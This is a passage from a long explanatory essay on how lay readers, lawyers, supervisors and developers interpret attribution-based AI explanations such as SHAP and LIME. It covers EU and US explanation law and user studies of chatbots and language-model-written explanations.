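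The postcode example supports her view on discrimination. The group averages show the 12-point gap immediately, while an auditor who read the attribution scores in the more common way would miss it. But to calculate the averages, the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, which many lenders may not record. In a model with hundreds of features, the auditor would also want to know where the gap comes from, and attribution scores could point to the postcode.

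Some unfair decisions create no gap between groups. If equal shares of both groups apply at three in the morning and lose 20 points for it, the group averages stay equal, but those applicants have still lost points for a bad reason. An attribution might reveal this, and so might rerunning the model with a different hour, if somebody thought to try it.

Buijsman objects to relying on accuracy for another reason. In most high-risk settings a person makes the final decision, and that person may use an accurate system badly. In one experiment he cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse overall with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate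 one, apparently because they put in less effort.

These results show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the final decisions, but not that explanations would improve those decisions. Buijsman accepts that current explanations typically fall short. Someone who shares Krishnan's view could measure the decisions people make with the system instead of the system's outputs, and would probably be right to.

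His own proposal is to require an explanation of the decision rather than the model. A loan officer could use an opaque model to gather or check information, as long as she could explain a refusal without referring to the model's output. The bank could not let the model decide and ask her only to look over the results. This rule would meet much of the lawyers' demand for reasons, but banks would lose some of the savings that lead them to use such models.

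Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm serves fairness and contestability better if it can help people understand why its decision is correct than if its inner workings are open to inspection. This is close to what the ethicist wants, but a model can reach a correct decision for a bad reason. The applicant who applied at three in the morning might also have had debts that would have justified a refusal. A letter about her debts could show that the bank was right to refuse her, but she would need a faithful account of the model to learn that it had never used them.

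## Who has to do the interpreting under current law?

European and American law mostly makes the company that makes a decision or supplies the model responsible for the interpreting, not the person the decision affects. The table covers a case in which the bank sends the refused applicant only "income, −11" and "missed payments, −9". None of these rules mentions attribution scores, so the middle column is an inference from their wording.

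| Rule | Are the bare scores enough? | Who must turn them into an account |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Almost certainly not | The company responsible for the automated decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No, without instructions for reading them | The supplier of the system, for the bank |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The bank, for the applicant |
| US credit notices | Perhaps, because plain feature names can count as reasons | The lender, but only as far as naming the reasons |

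### A phone contract in Austria

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by purely automated means. For years it was unclear how much the company had to reveal. The leading answer is the Court of Justice's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which arose from a dispute over a phone contract.

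An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked about the logic of the assessment, the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit standing was very good, so the explanation did not fit the refusal.

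One Austrian court ruled that this was not enough, and the court that had to enforce the ruling appointed an expert to say what was missing. The expert thought CK should get the personal data used, the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

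The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet that standard. The company must explain the model even if it is complex.

The right exists so that people can challenge a decision, and the Court of Justice reasoned that they cannot do so fully unless they understand the reasons for it. The applicant cannot tell from "−11" whom the bank compared her with or what the points measure. Two bars are more concise than a formula, and the GDPR encourages companies to use visual aids where appropriate. But even the data-protection lawyers who looked at SHAP plots found them hard to use, so a bank could hardly assume that its customers would find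 them intelligible.

The choice of method could also matter legally. The explanation has to let the person understand which of her data the company used. Conditional SHAP gave the applicant's rent a score of −10 even though the model used only income, so a bank that sent her that score would misinform her about which data it used. An unfaithful attribution would have a similar problem, because it would not describe what the bank "actually applied".

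In the judgment, the Court also suggests that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The bank cannot read this off its attribution scores and would have to rerun the model. The Court's suggestion is much closer to a counterfactual explanation, although it only says that a national court *could* find such information sufficient. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats the suggestion in similarly cautious terms.

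Companies often object that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, but the Court of Justice held that this blanket exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A judge may therefore have to interpret the formula before the applicant sees any of it, probably with the help of an expert like the one in Vienna.

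The company that rejects an applicant is not always the one that has to explain why. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, summarises a 2023 ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when dealing with the person. CK could therefore demand an explanation from the agency instead of the phone operator. An agency that does not know a lender's cut-off can explain a score but cannot say how large a change would have led to approval, so its explanation may leave a gap.

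### Supplier, bank and applicant under the AI Act

If a loan officer really makes the decision and the model only advises, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply. The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and the Act splits the work of explaining these systems between two companies.

Article 13 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output, and to provide instructions for use. A supplier whose software printed "−11" without naming the reference would probably fall short, because the bank's staff could not interpret the number either. But the supplier owes this duty to the bank, so a chart with a good technical manual could satisfy Article 13 even if no applicant could understand the chart.

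Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system, here the bank, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Attribution scores describe the model's output but leave out what the loan officer did with it. She may have followed the model without much thought, or she may have refused the loan because of something in the file that was not given to the model. The bank has to explain that part itself. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it should matter most to people refused by an official who was shown a score.

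The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 13 therefore does not yet bind suppliers of credit models. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, so its starting date may not have changed, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. If the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not yet apply, the applicant may have little basis for invoking it before December 2027.

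### Reasons without numbers in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require an American lender that refuses credit to state its specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The notice does not need numbers, however, so the bank could delete the −11 and the −9 and keep the feature names.

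The official commentary on Regulation B requires little interpretation from lenders. A lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant with seven open accounts could therefore get a notice that gave "number of accounts" as a reason, and would have to work out for herself whether she had too many or too few.

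The commentary also leaves the choice of comparison group to the lender. To choose reasons from a scoring system, the lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who scored at or just above the cut-off. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. In a model with hundreds of features, the choice of comparison group could decide which reasons appear on the notice.

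Both methods assume that each factor contributes its own points, as on a traditional scorecard. The commentary does not explain how to divide points between factors that interact, so a lender using a complex model has to decide whether Shapley values are close enough to the commentary's methods.

For a few years, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau offered lenders guidance on complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. Its central point, as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, was that a lender cannot excuse breaking the rules by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. A second circular, 2023-03, explained how to use the bureau's sample notices properly.

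Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The bureau said it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but a June 2026 copy of its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed both.

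The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons. The circulars were the bureau's reading of those rules, and according to the Federal Register notice, guidance is generally non-binding. A bank that argued today that its model was too opaque to explain would still need support in the regulation, and seems unlikely to find it. Applicants have lost an explicit official statement to quote in a complaint, and the bureau is probably somewhat less interested in pursuing one. Other federal agencies and the states share parts of the bureau's authority.

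### What bank supervisors are told to expect

Supervisors also need explanations, to judge whether a bank understands its model well enough to manage the risks. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), published a paper on this subject, *Managing explanations*, in September 2025. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) wrote it in their own names, not on behalf of the BIS.

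Of the model risk management guidelines reviewed from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, only a couple mention explainability by name, although most imply it, for instance by expecting senior managers to understand the models they approve. The guidelines deal mainly with a bank's internal practices and do not explicitly cover what it owes the customers a model affects. They also differ on models bought from other companies. The Emirates' central bank says that a model the bank does not fully understand is not fit for purpose, while Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to check a purchased model using the best information available.

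The paper discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, and warns supervisors about five weaknesses:

- the explanation may not represent what the model did
- a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation
- it may not hold for a broader population
- nobody has an accepted measure of whether it is correct or complete
- a misleading explanation can look plausible

The paper's examples show how easily interpretation can go wrong, even among specialists. To illustrate how SHAP might help consumers, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat a sentence from an international body of insurance supervisors, which tells a customer that her premium was influenced by her driving history ("40% impact"), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). The percentages leave out the sign and the reference, so she cannot tell whether her driving history raised or lowered the premium, or compared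 with whose. The paper also misdescribes LIME as giving higher weights to risk factors whose outputs stay similar to the original, when it gives higher weights to altered inputs that are close to the original.

The paper suggests that a counterfactual may suit ordinary customers better than a technical explanation. For example, a bank could tell a customer that it would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower. This agrees with the Court of Justice's suggestion, although the paper bases its view on research into what people can follow, not on the law.

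Their main proposals concern the guidelines. For important decisions, supervisors could require banks to use models that people can understand directly, or at least explain opaque ones with sufficiently informative methods. Banks would set explainability standards for each use and document how they met them. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs.

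The paper also suggests requiring several methods to suit different audiences, since one may not be informative enough. That could help if each method addressed a separate question. But several attribution charts for the same refusal could shift the difficulty to the supervisor, since even data scientists struggle to choose between conflicting explanations.

The most contentious proposal would let banks use some models that fall somewhat short of the standards, if they clearly outperform simpler ones. In return, banks would accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic shutoffs for extreme situations. When banks use complex models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict the models to certain kinds of exposure or set a stricter minimum for the result. This trade seems sensible where the concern is the bank's financial soundness.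 A European bank would still have to explain a refusal to the applicant, because complexity is no excuse under the GDPR.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that supervisors will have to train their own staff to understand the explanations banks submit, and call this "no trivial task". They report no test of how well supervisors understand such explanations now.

### Writing a rule that developers can follow

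Requiring an intelligible account only helps if the people who must produce it can do so, and in practice they are often software developers. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to write a better rule. Two undergraduates, one in sociology and one in computer science, led the ten-week summer project, with doctoral students and professors as advisers.

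For seven weeks the sociology student drafted a policy, and the computer science student tried to comply with it, using models that predicted things like heart disease or loan defaults. Sometimes she looked for loopholes by producing a bad explanation that still met the policy. The early drafts were vague. One required developers to indicate the tool's "confidence", which could have meant several things. A later draft limited explanations to three lines of 12-point type, and the engineering side could not fit enough information into them.

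The group became more specific about who needed an explanation and for what. After several weeks it also realised that technical evidence such as a SHAP plot could not show whether anyone understood an explanation, and that developers would often need to test explanations on people. That is the project's most useful conclusion, because a policy can require such a test without prescribing a particular display.

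In one episode, however, the policy side made much the same mistake as lay readers, even though they were writing rules about explanations. They preferred a SHAP plot for heart disease because it included blood cholesterol as well as age and sex, and so seemed to show patients what they could change, which a SHAP plot cannot do.

The project produced no single policy that the group would recommend widely. With only two students in the leading roles, it also could not show how other developers would respond. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, tested this.

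### What 194 developers produced

The participants were students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, and 29% of them had already worked in industry as software engineers or data scientists. They received a model that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They spent about eight hours writing a general explanation of the device, like a handbook, and an explanation of one person's result. They had attended lectures and a lab session on explanation methods but had no training in talking to patients.

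The first experiment randomly assigned 124 participants to one of six versions of a policy. Half the versions contained a single sentence that asked for plain-language documentation and clear explanations. The other half added a detailed list of requirements, including a reading level suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds. At each length, one version said the purpose was to help people work with the AI, one said it was to preserve their dignity, and one gave no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grade.

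The wording made little difference. Participants tended to write what they already knew how to write, such as the model's accuracy, and often ignored the rest. Many claimed to have complied when they obviously had not. Almost every explanation of an individual result (98%) highlighted parts of the photograph, usually with an off-the-shelf tool, and many included no guidance on how to read the highlighting.

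In the second experiment, another 70 students received the detailed policy, and this time complying with it counted towards their grade. Compliance improved on most requirements but stayed low on some. Only 20% reported which personal data the device had used, and 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, only four explanations of individual results met the reading level.

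Nahar and colleagues also judged whether the intended readers could have used the explanations. The table shows the four problems they found.

| Problem | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Even an expert could not interpret it | 7% of individual explanations, 12% of general ones | SHAP output without labels |
| It required knowledge of machine learning | 88% of all solutions | "Confusion matrix" in a text for nurses |
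| It required medical knowledge | 22% of individual explanations | "Neovascularization" in a text for patients |
| It ignored how people would use the device | 66% of all solutions | No advice on what to do next |

One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Another produced a waterfall chart with a bar labelled "image_embedding_973", which means as little to a patient as "V217" did to the loan applicant. These were extreme cases. Far more often, an explanation made sense to other developers but not to the nurse or patient it was meant for.

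Stricter enforcement significantly reduced only the last problem, mainly in the general explanations. This may be because participants could add the facts the policy required about limitations and misuse without thinking much about their readers. A requirement to be clear was harder to meet this way. One participant complained that "Engineers should be spending more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation".

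The comparison between the two experiments is less rigorous than the comparison within the first experiment. The second group came from a later semester, and the researchers told them to write for nurses and patients, whereas the first group had to choose its own audience. Enforcement alone might not explain the improved compliance. But compliance did not improve on a requirement that the researchers dropped from the second policy, which suggests that the grading did have an effect.

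The researchers judged the quality of the explanations themselves, and no patient or nurse tried to use them. They had interviewed patients, medical professionals and regulators beforehand, but they acknowledge that they may have been harsher than ordinary readers. A company could also give its developers more time, or a designer and a clinician to work with. The 88% is therefore an informed estimate of the share of explanations that would fail, and it probably fits untrained developers working alone better than a well-run company.

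Some participants did write explanations that seemed suitable for patients. One told the patient in plain words that the scan showed a serious condition, described what it could do to her sight and advised her to see a specialist urgently. Even the better explanations included material the clinicians would have left out, such as a highlighted photograph and instructions for reading it. The clinicians preferred to give patients the result, the next step and someone to call with questions.

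## What kinds of help reduce misreading?

Replacing colours with bars removed one distortion in how people read highlighted text, but no display can add information that is missing from the scores. The loan applicant wants to know what to change, and her chart doesn't show that. She has to realise this and then find the answer elsewhere.

### More explanations, same mistakes

For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no formal training in machine learning. They discussed an applicant called Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit. A model had given him a score of 31, and approval required 50. The participants saw three explanations, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied.

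For each explanation, the nine participants said which features had mattered most, whether a given feature had counted for or against Alex, whether increasing it would raise his score, and what would bring him to 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions, but participants rarely said so. All nine judged a feature's importance by the shape or steepness of its curve. This is a mistake because a feature with a steep curve can have little effect on Alex's score if he is average on it. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, although a feature can appear there just because a small change in it is enough to bring him to 50.

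Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after a term for software that hides details its users turn out to need. To tell that steepness does not measure importance, a reader must know how the software drew the curve, and the display does not show this.

The participants then saw all three explanations on one screen, which together contained the information needed to answer every question. They could have corrected most of their mistakes, but they tended to choose the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the features by their curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match this ranking, and took the match as confirmation that curves show importance. Another could not make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

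Finally, participants asked a chatbot their questions. It replied with a suitable explanation but did not say why the earlier one was unsuitable. One participant who had been studying Alex's SHAP chart received a ranking of features for all applicants. The two rankings differed, as they often do, and the participant found this "very confusing". Another participant read about SHAP charts but still believed that a counterfactual lists the important features.

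Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is. The participants had also just defended their answers aloud to an interviewer, which may have made them slower to change their minds. Still, the interviews give supervisors a reason to be cautious about requiring banks to supply several explanations of the same decision, because a second explanation may not help readers until they know what each one is for.

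### Stating the limits and then answering the question

Students often keep a mistaken belief when a textbook only gives them the correct one. They are more likely to drop it if the text names the mistake, explains why it is wrong and offers an alternative. Xuan and colleagues used this principle to build a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It compares each question with a prepared description of what the displayed explanation can and cannot support. If the explanation can't support an answer, the chatbot says so, gives the reason, and shows another explanation that can.

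Suppose the loan applicant asked such a chatbot whether a higher income would raise her score. It would tell her that the −11 compares her current income with other applicants' incomes and does not predict how a change in income would affect her score. It would then show her a graph of her score at different incomes.

A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies, but ordinary software calculates the scores and draws the charts. This prevents the language model from inventing numbers, though it can still choose the wrong chart. The researchers checked 100 of the 1,251 questions people asked the Navigator and found that it had chosen the right tool for 83.

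They tested the idea online with 316 people, half of whom saw SHAP charts and half curves. Everyone practised on two applicants with one of three kinds of help, then took the ten-question test described earlier, on two new applicants and without a chatbot. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. On unanswerable questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell".

| Help during practice | SHAP, answerable | SHAP, unanswerable | Curves, unanswerable |
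|---|---|---|---|
| A short note on what the explanation shows | 67.6 | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| A chatbot that stated the explanation's limits | 79.2 | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| The full Navigator, which also showed a suitable explanation | 80.4 | 65.7 | 60.6 |

On unanswerable questions, results improved significantly with each step down the table. Results on answerable questions also went up, whereas a habit of answering "cannot tell" would have lowered them. People seem to have learned something about what the chart shows as well as what it leaves out.

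Xuan and colleagues think the additional explanation helps by giving people a contrast. Someone told that a curve does not measure importance still wants to know what was important, and seeing a chart that does measure it helps them tell the two apart. This is plausible. Extra time is unlikely to explain the difference between the two chatbots, because people spent 15.7 minutes on the whole study with one and 16.2 with the other.

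Time is a more serious problem for the comparison with the short note, since people who got only the note finished in 10.1 minutes. The chatbot groups also received sample questions to try, some close to those in the test, such as whether improving an applicant's on-time payment rate would increase the score. Part of their advantage may therefore have come from practising for the test and from knowing that some questions would have no answer.

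The experiment had no group that received further explanations without a statement of limits, so the evidence that this statement is necessary comes from the nine interviews. It also had no group that received a full list of limits on paper, without a chatbot. Xuan and colleagues argue that readers would struggle to pick out the relevant limit from such a list, which seems right for a long one. A bank would still want to know how much three printed sentences could reduce misreading, because they cost almost nothing.

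Even with the most help, people missed about a third of the unanswerable questions about SHAP charts and two-fifths of those about curves. They took the test immediately after practising, so they may later forget some of what they learned. But the improvement from 29% to 66% is large, and the test measured what people could conclude from the chart rather than how they felt about it.

The statement of limits raised the share of unanswerable questions that people recognised from 28.7% to 49.7%, but their ratings of the SHAP charts did not reflect this benefit. People did not find the charts significantly easier to understand after using either chatbot, and those who had heard only about the limits rated the charts as less detailed than people with the short note did. A bank that chose its notices by customer satisfaction might well remove the statement of limits.

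### Paragraphs written by a language model

A paragraph of text beside the chart is easier to provide. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people displays such as SHAP charts, LIME charts and heatmaps in seven scenarios, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the system by 0.26, both on five-point scales. People who had seen the fewest such displays before gained the most.

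A further analysis suggested that trust rose because people felt they understood more. Higher trust is desirable only if they did understand more, and Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not objectively measure what people believed about the model.

*ContextualSHAP* also relied on ratings, from only seven people. The five lay readers gave a SHAP chart alone an average of 1.55 out of 5 for understandability. The average rose to 2.64 with ordinary ChatGPT text added, and to 3.28 when ChatGPT also received descriptions of the features and the model's purpose. The two doctors rated all three versions higher, between 3.25 and 4.2, and wanted shorter text. Their preference may be justified, since *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed readers down and left them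 less satisfied.

How much people like a text explanation can depend on whether they see it beside a chart. In *Mind the XAI Gap*, Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025) asked 56 people, most of them from scientific or technical fields, to rate explanations of a model that sorted fitness-tracker data by well-being. Some saw a LIME chart and others saw a paragraph written by a language model. On a scale from −3 to 3 for practical qualities such as clarity, the chart scored 0.17 and the paragraph 0.46, a difference that was not significant. When everyone then saw both side by side, the chart fell to −0.16 and the paragraph rose to 1.00. A refused applicant would normally receive only one version, so the smaller difference probably better predicts her reaction.

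Tests of understanding are more informative, but the evidence from them is less clear. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 project, XAIStories, that turned SHAP scores into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases, which measures only plausibility. Their objective understanding of the model's reasoning also reportedly tended to improve greatly, which would be the best result for generated text so far. But the claim about understanding needs some caution, because Truss and colleagues describe the same project as focusing on outcomes such as convincingness, speed and confidence.

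*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) gave comprehension questions to 18 computer science students who used a tool that displays how a language model works. The tool's attribution heatmap received the study's lowest rating for ease of use. The students' experience with language models did not correlate significantly with their scores, which the paper takes as a sign that the tool helps novices catch up. However, the correlation was 0.30, and a sample of 18 is too small to rule out a real advantage for the more experienced students.

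### Does the text stay true to the scores?

A generated paragraph can misdescribe a chart that represents the model accurately. While developing *ContextualSHAP*, the researchers found that ChatGPT sometimes confused the waterfall chart's symbols for the model's average output and its output for the patient. If ChatGPT made the same mistake with the loan applicant's chart, it could tell her that she had scored 50. The researchers added definitions of the symbols to ChatGPT's instructions but did not report how many errors remained.

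Their published example, from a model that predicts liver disease, has a subtler problem, which is that the text makes out-of-scope inferences for the patient. One patient's high level of a liver enzyme called GGT added 0.20 to the predicted risk. The text says that this level might indicate liver or bile-duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use", but nothing in the score concerns drinking. Another paragraph describes a chart of average score sizes, which cannot show whether a high or a low value raises the risk, yet it says that high levels of another enzyme, ALT, suggest liver damage. This may be sound medicine, but a patient could easily take it as a description of the model.

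Paraschou and colleagues gave the language model an even larger role by having it estimate the importance of each feature itself, instead of receiving scores from LIME. After seeing a few examples of LIME's output, one model, LLaMA3, ranked the features in 20 new cases much as LIME did (correlation 0.92). Without examples, its ranking was almost unrelated to LIME's (correlation 0.01).

Readers could not have detected this from the writing. The explanations produced without examples had no grammatical errors and scored slightly higher for coherence than those produced with several examples, which averaged 0.81 errors. The 0.92 also offers only limited reassurance, because it comes from comparing LIME with a list of numbers intended for experts, not with the paragraph that lay readers see, and LIME may itself be unfaithful to the model.

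The sample paragraph shows that turning the list into text can change a fact about how the model sorts data into a claim about what makes a person feel bad. It describes low exertion and a low step count as factors that "may be contributing to their negative well-being", but the model had only assigned an hour of data to a group that the researchers had labelled "negative well-being".

Checking a paragraph against the scores it describes is easier than checking the scores against the model, because the correct numbers and signs are known. Explingo, a 2024 system that *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes, has one language model write the text and another grade its accuracy and completeness. The second model could miss the same errors as the first, so a person should probably check a sample. For a chart with two bars, a fixed sentence with blanks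 for the numbers would be safer than generated text, whether a model or a person checks it.

### Adding context and letting people explore

People can also write the additional information themselves. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, worked with a website that calculates the price of car insurance and shows how each customer's details affected it. They added three kinds of context:

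- how the system works and how to read the explanation
- why an insurer uses each feature, which they wanted insurance experts to write
- what else might affect the price, and which of the customer's details do not affect it

The last of these deals with a misreading that a chart of scores cannot prevent. Customers may suspect that the name and phone number they have to enter changed the price.

The researchers also let customers rearrange the features and see how the price would change if a feature had a different value. On the loan applicant's chart, trying another value would show that an ordinary payment record adds 14 points, not 9.

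Eighty people without expertise in insurance or machine learning each used one of four versions of the website: plain, with context, with exploration, or with both. Context and exploration each made people more satisfied. Context also improved their understanding, though the effect was just short of statistically significant, and adding exploration to it brought no further benefit. In an earlier, smaller online pilot, reported in *Contextualising local explanations for non-expert users*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2021) also found hints that context helps people understand.

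Two suggestive results from the same team make it likely enough that context helps a little to justify another study, but they do not establish that it does. It is more surprising that exploration did not clearly help, since it gives people answers that the chart lacks. In the interviews about Alex, people often failed to use the right explanation even when it was on the screen, and something similar may have happened here. This result is also a reason not to put every useful feature on the same page.

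### Similar cases

A system can show past cases that resemble the present one instead of showing scores. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, similar images helped people judge everyday photographs but made them worse at judging dog breeds. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) looked for a better way to choose examples for readers who don't know the subject.

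In one study, 98 English speakers saw handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, along with a model's reading of each digit. They judged whether the reading was right, using three training images with the same label. One group saw images close to the digit being judged. The other group saw images close to a typical example of the label, chosen by giving weight to the parts that two attribution methods had marked as important. Neither group saw the attributions.

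People with the more typical examples correctly judged 70% of the model's readings, compared with 65% in the other group, and took about 13 seconds per digit instead of 16. They were better at noticing the model's mistakes and no more likely to doubt its correct readings. This is probably because the images closest to a misread digit tend to share its oddities, which makes the mistake look reasonable, while a typical example makes it obvious that the digit doesn't match the model's reading.

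The same could happen with loans. If the bank showed the applicant the refused customers most like her, almost any refusal would seem normal. Showing her typical refused customers instead might reveal that she does not resemble them.

Everyone in the study saw examples of similar cases and nobody saw an attribution chart, so the results don't show whether examples are better than charts or than no explanation. Half of the model's readings were wrong, so participants had more reason to expect mistakes than they would with a good model. Examples help people judge whether an output is right, but they don't show which features produced it. The applicant could reasonably suspect a mistake and still not know which record to check.

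### Training the reader

An official who reads attribution scores every week could take a course on them, but someone who receives a single rejection letter will not. In the Navigator experiment, six or seven minutes of asking the chatbot questions helped participants read charts about people they had not seen before, even though they no longer had the chatbot during the test. This is some evidence that a course would work. It is unclear whether the participants would have done as well a month later or with a different kind of chart.

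In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), participants tried a tool that explains a model's output with rules and diagrams. Those who had the diagrams said the tool's biggest disadvantage was the lack of detailed instructions for reading them. Participants also said the explanations would have been much easier to follow with meaningful feature names and a realistic case, such as a loan application.

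Research on mistaken beliefs suggests teaching people about particular misreadings. General training in machine learning probably won't solve the problem, since experienced developers misuse these tools too. A training sheet for policymakers might pair a tempting conclusion with the reason it does not follow and a better way to check, as in this entry: "A score of zero for group membership does not mean that both groups fare equally well. The model may use postcodes that differ between the groups. Comparing the groups' average outputs will show whether the results differ." The sheet should be tested before anyone assumes that it works, and the test should include conclusions that the sheet doesn't mention.

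### A specialist in between

Before language models could write the text, data scientists and subject specialists interpreted explanations by hand. Paraschou and colleagues mention this mainly as a drawback, because it takes time and skilled people. No experiment in this section compared readers who had such help with readers who did not, so the argument for involving a specialist depends on what that person could do.

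*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a 2022 study in which non-experts wanted to know whether an explanation was correct, to ask their own questions, and to see explanations for particular groups in the data. A specialist with access to the model could help by running a faithfulness test, rerunning a loan application with a different payment record, and comparing the results across groups. The specialist could also ask the applicant what she wants to know, and tell her when neither the attribution chart nor the model can answer it.

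But explaining a model's output to non-specialists takes more than technical skill. The data scientists who saw conflicting explanations mostly chose between them arbitrarily, and the developers who wrote for patients usually assumed too much knowledge. The task may need two people, one who can query the model and one who knows the readers. If both work for the bank, they also have a reason to make its decision look sound.

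The expert in the Austrian phone-contract case had no such loyalty, because a court had appointed him or her. An independent inquiry like that would be far too expensive for every refused phone contract, but it is more realistic for a regulator deciding whether thousands of people should be subject to the same model.

### Using a model that needs no attribution

In the 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should avoid the problem by basing such decisions on models they can understand directly. An explanation that imitates a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. The reader does not know which cases those are. Rudin also disputes that a model has to be complex to be accurate, particularly when the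 data consist of meaningful variables, as in a loan application.

Her point about imitation applies most directly to LIME, which fits a simple stand-in for the model. Exact SHAP scores do not imitate the model in this way. Their weakness is that they can be correct and still not tell a reader what she wants to know, and a simple enough model avoids that as well. Suppose the bank's whole model were this table of scores:

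| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income | 50 | 46 |
| Low income | 44 | 30 |

The applicant could find her score of 30 in the corner and see that an ordinary payment record would raise it to 44. She would not need a reference, or a rule for dividing the extra 10 points that the model subtracts when both problems occur.

Real credit models have more than two features, and lay readers often misread even small models. In the disease-risk experiment, only half of them read a formula or a decision tree correctly, and most did not recognise what it left unspecified. For images, researchers including Rudin have built networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. Ford and Keane caution that such systems often rely on a familiarity with the subject that non-experts may lack.

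These results suggest that non-specialists need help reading even a simple model. They do not weaken Rudin's case for using one where it is accurate enough, because a misreading of the model is easier to correct than a misreading of an attribution. If the applicant misunderstands the table, she can phone the bank, and an employee can use the same table to work out the right answer with her.
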